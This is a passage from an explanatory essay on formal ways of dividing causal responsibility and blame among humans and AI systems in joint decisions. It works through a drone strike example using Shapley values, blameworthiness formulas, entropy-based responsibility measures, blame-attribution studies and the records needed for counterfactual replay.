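| Approvals needed (all three approve) | Degree of responsibility of each | Total | Shapley share of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |

The pilot could have saved the aircraft by refusing if all three approvals were necessary, but could have done little alone if one was enough. The degree of responsibility reflects this difference, but the Shapley value does not. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) likewise treats the degree of responsibility as comparable between cases, and Shapley-type shares as comparing the members within one case.

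Within a single case, though, the Shapley value can be more informative than the degree of responsibility. Suppose that stopping the shot requires refusals from the pilot and at least one of the other two members. All three still have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but the Shapley value gives the pilot 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. The Shapley value is also better suited to a court dividing damages, because the shares add up to 1, although an air force reviewing its approval rules would learn more from the degree of responsibility.

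Shapley shares also depend on whom the inquiry counts. If it adds the general who fielded the drone, and nobody could have fired without that decision, the general gets 1/2 and the pilot's share drops from 1/3 to 1/6, while the pilot's degree of responsibility stays at 1/2. An inquiry that counts only those present on the day can therefore double the pilot's apparent share.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts the Shapley value to machines that sometimes fail by chance. In its example, two driverless vehicles approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. The first vehicle's brakes would have failed 20% of the time and the second's 60%. If both vehicles had tried to brake, they would still have crashed 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the time.

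The first vehicle's decision not to brake raises the risk from 12% to 60% if the second brakes, and from 20% to 100% if the second does not. The average increase is 64 percentage points, so the first vehicle's share is 0.64. The same calculation gives the second vehicle a share of 0.24. Neither vehicle is responsible for the remaining 0.12, because that risk exists even if both brake.

The vehicle with better brakes gets the larger share, because it had a better chance of preventing the crash. This is reasonable for a decision at the junction, but it could reward bad engineering. If the first vehicle's brakes had also failed 60% of the time, its share would have been only 0.32. To prevent this, an inquiry would have to count the decision to fit poor brakes as well.

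### What each member believed and could have done

None of these scores depends on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

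Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of avoiding the harm. Compare what a person did with one alternative. Let δ be how much likelier the person thought the harm was after the actual choice than after the alternative, and let c be the extra cost of the alternative. The degree of blameworthiness is then

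δ × (N − c) / N

where N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less an excuse based on cost counts. The person's overall score is the highest value for any alternative.

Suppose the pilot thought that approving the shot immediately carried a 10% risk of hitting a friendly aircraft. The figures below for the danger to the pilot are invented.

| Alternative | Risk the pilot expected | δ | Extra cost (c) | Score if N = 100 | Score if N = 1,000 |
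| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take a second look | 2% | 0.08 | 30 | 0.056 | 0.078 |
| Break off the attack | 0% | 0.10 | 60 | 0.040 | 0.094 |

The pilot's main failing was not looking again if N = 100, but not breaking off if N = 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of N to whoever is judging, so the formula makes a moral disagreement explicit without resolving it.

The scores are low because the pilot thought a mistake was unlikely. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) point out in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* that an inquiry can instead use the beliefs the pilot ought to have had. If the briefing had warned that the drone often mislabels aircraft seen from below, the pilot should have expected a higher risk.

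*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies blameworthiness to teams of people and AI by setting a level of knowledge for each party. For a drone, that level would probably depend on what its makers should have learned from testing.

Judging people one at a time can also assign almost no blame for harm that a group caused together. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway and joins in, so the fish die out. Each fisherman is almost blameless, since holding back alone would not have saved the fish. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore score the group by how much it could have reduced the risk by coordinating and how burdensome that would have been, then divide the score among its members with the Shapley value. They show that no other division meets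 three conditions they consider fair, including that the shares add up to the group's total.

This method can assign some blame to a person who made the right choice. In another of their examples, a committee of seven votes down a good bill. A member who voted for it gets a score of 0.022, compared with 0.073 for an otherwise identical member who opposed it, because the supporter could have put more pressure on the others. Similarly, a controller who refused the shot but never warned the pilot would receive some blame.

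Some philosophers reject dividing responsibility into individual shares. In 1968 David Cooper compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients rather than a measurable amount of each.

### Decisions that respond to one another

The three approvals may not be independent. If the pilot and the controller always copy the drone, a refusal by the drone would have stopped the shot. The drone's degree of responsibility is then 1, while theirs remains 1/2.

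Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study longer sequences, in which each agent sees only part of the situation and reacts to what it sees. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin notices and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. A widely used definition of causation, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the poison had still gone there. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that does not count the bodyguard's choice as a cause. Similarly, if a flight lead sends a drone to cover the left and loses an aircraft to an enemy who saw this and attacked from the right,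 the lead's choice perhaps should not count as a cause. When Triantafyllou and colleagues corrected for this and one other kind of counter-intuitive cause in simulated card games, the maximum total change in the players' responsibility scores ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the formula.

They also consider an assassin who poisons the water at the first opportunity and would have done so at the second if the first had passed. Under Chockler and Halpern's approach, this assassin scores 1/2, because saving the victim would have meant changing two decisions. An assassin without a back-up plan would score 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues give both assassins 1, so that nobody can lower their score by being more persistent.

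This correction is important for software that makes many decisions a second. If a drone would have tried to fire again at each of its next nine decisions, the older formula gives it a responsibility of 1/10, while the newer one gives it 1.

Shares of responsibility are also hard to compute for long sequences of actions. An agent that acts ten times a second makes 60 decisions in six seconds, and there are about 10⁸² orders in which to consider them. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, search for causes selectively instead of checking every possibility. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) estimates each action's Shapley share from a sample of alternative histories that fit the recorded one.

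Other methods are for narrower questions. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides the effect of one action among the agents who reacted to it. This could help an inquiry work out how much of the harm from a drone's wrong label came through the pilot and how much through the controller. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) accounts for how far an input would have to change to prevent a failure, whereas the basic formula counts a turn two degrees too wide and one forty degrees too wide as one change each.

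### How much the person adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's average contribution over many decisions instead of scoring a single event. They use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome in which yes has probability p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

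It is 1 if both outcomes are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The person's share is

H(outcome, given the machine's output) / H(outcome)

or the fraction of the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen what the machine recommended.

Suppose approvals and refusals are equally common, so the entropy of the outcome is 1, and the pilot is equally likely to follow either recommendation:

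| How often the pilot follows the machine | Pilot's share |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

A pilot can have a high share of responsibility without improving the team's decisions. Suppose the machine is wrong 5% of the time. One pilot overrules it in exactly those cases, and the team makes no errors. Another overrules it whenever a 20-sided die lands on 1. This pilot misses 95% of the machine's errors and overrules 5% of its correct recommendations, so the team is wrong 9.5% of the time. Both pilots have a share of 29%. A pilot who ignores the machine and flips a coin has a share of 100%, and one who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends has 0%, despite reversing every decision. The measure reflects how well the machine's output predicts what happens, so an air force would also need to check whether the pilot's interventions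 help.

Douer and Meyer apply this measure to a simplified weapon whose operator optimally combines the machine's opinion with other evidence. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20%. Requiring a person to approve each shot may therefore leave that person with little to contribute. However, the share rises if the operator and the designers disagree about which errors are worse. An operator who especially fears hitting friendly aircraft should rely less on a machine set to avoid missing enemies, even if its sensors are better.

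The model ignores time, so it treats an operator who must approve a shot the same as one who can only veto it. Ignoring time is a serious omission when a pilot has six seconds to notice a mistake.

### How people judge their own share

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students in a simulated factory. The students accepted or rejected parts by their length, knowing that defective ones were longer on average. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified each part. One machine was right 69% of the time and another 87%. The researchers varied how much the lengths of good and defective parts overlapped, so that half of the students were about as accurate as the first machine and the other half about as accurate as the second.

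| Student | Machine | Best share | Measured share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The less accurate students overrated themselves when they worked with the accurate machine, and would have done better by copying it every time. A second experiment, with 30 students, produced almost the same share of responsibility, 43%. When the researchers set the accurate machine so cautiously that it rejected 65% of good parts, the students' share rose to 85%, somewhat above the predicted 73%.

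The students' ratings of their own contribution closely tracked their measured shares, and they judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves. But their ratings depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on what they had done. A pilot's account of how much they relied on a drone could have the same weakness, so an inquiry should compare it with the record.

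People seem to judge the human member more harshly after something goes wrong. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies (1,801 participants in total) of morally serious mistakes for which a pair was jointly responsible. Participants held a person more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as that person. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated a person higher than an AI for causing harm (83 against 57) and for blame (87 against 57), even in a scenario where the AI gave the instructions and the person had little discretion.

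The evidence is mixed. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites conflicting studies of whether people blame a machine or a human more for the same kind of car crash. It also describes an experiment in which people held a human drone pilot far more responsible for cancelling a strike than for launching it, but held artificial agents about equally responsible for either choice.

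*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degree of responsibility given by the formula roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But if a second drone replaced the pilot and made the same choices, the formula would give it the same score, while the studies from 2026 suggest that people would not hold it equally responsible. An inquiry could use the formula to check whether it was blaming the pilot only for being human.

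### Logs and replays

To use these formulas, investigators have to work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. They would need at least the following records:

| Record | What it helps investigators establish |
| --- | --- |
| The drone's observations, random numbers and exact software version | Whether a replay reproduces its decision, and which changes would have altered it |
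| What the pilot and controller saw and heard, with times | What each knew, and whether there was time to act |
| Every recommendation, approval and refusal, in order | Who was reacting to whom |
| Test reports and briefings | What each person should have expected |
| Many earlier decisions by the same pilot with the same software | The pilot's usual share under Douer and Meyer's measure |

The drone is the easiest team member to replay because investigators can rerun its frozen policy on the same kind of chip. They can only estimate how the pilot or the enemy would have reacted to a change.

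Even excellent test data may not settle what would have happened in a particular case. Triantafyllou and colleagues explain that several causal models can fit the same statistics and still imply different answers. Suppose the drone misidentifies aircraft 20% of the time on a first look and 10% on a second, and its first look at the friendly aircraft was wrong. The chance that a second look would have been right is 90% if errors on the two looks are independent, 50% if every second-look error happens on an aircraft the drone also got wrong the first time, and 100% if the two errors never happen on the same aircraft.

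Investigators could narrow this range by finding out why the drone makes mistakes. If the drone kept recording after the first look, they could also run the later sensor data through its software. Without such evidence, a single number for the pilot's failure to look again would be falsely precise.

Douer and Meyer's measure needs a lot of data on how often a pilot overrules the machine. It gives a pilot who does so five times in a hundred a 29% share of responsibility, and one who does so once in a hundred an 8% share. Few pilots will make a hundred real firing decisions, so most of the data would have to come from simulators. The measure also assumes that the person and the machine stay the same over time, an assumption that fails if the software changes every few weeks.

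No one seems to have published a use of any of these measures on a fielded military system, although an air force could have tried one privately. Douer and Meyer's weapon was a schematic example. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), an early demonstration of their measure, covered one simple form of automation and a single failure scenario. Investigators could test the more recent methods for sequences of decisions on recorded simulator fights by changing one decision, rerunning the fight and comparing the outcome with the formula's result.
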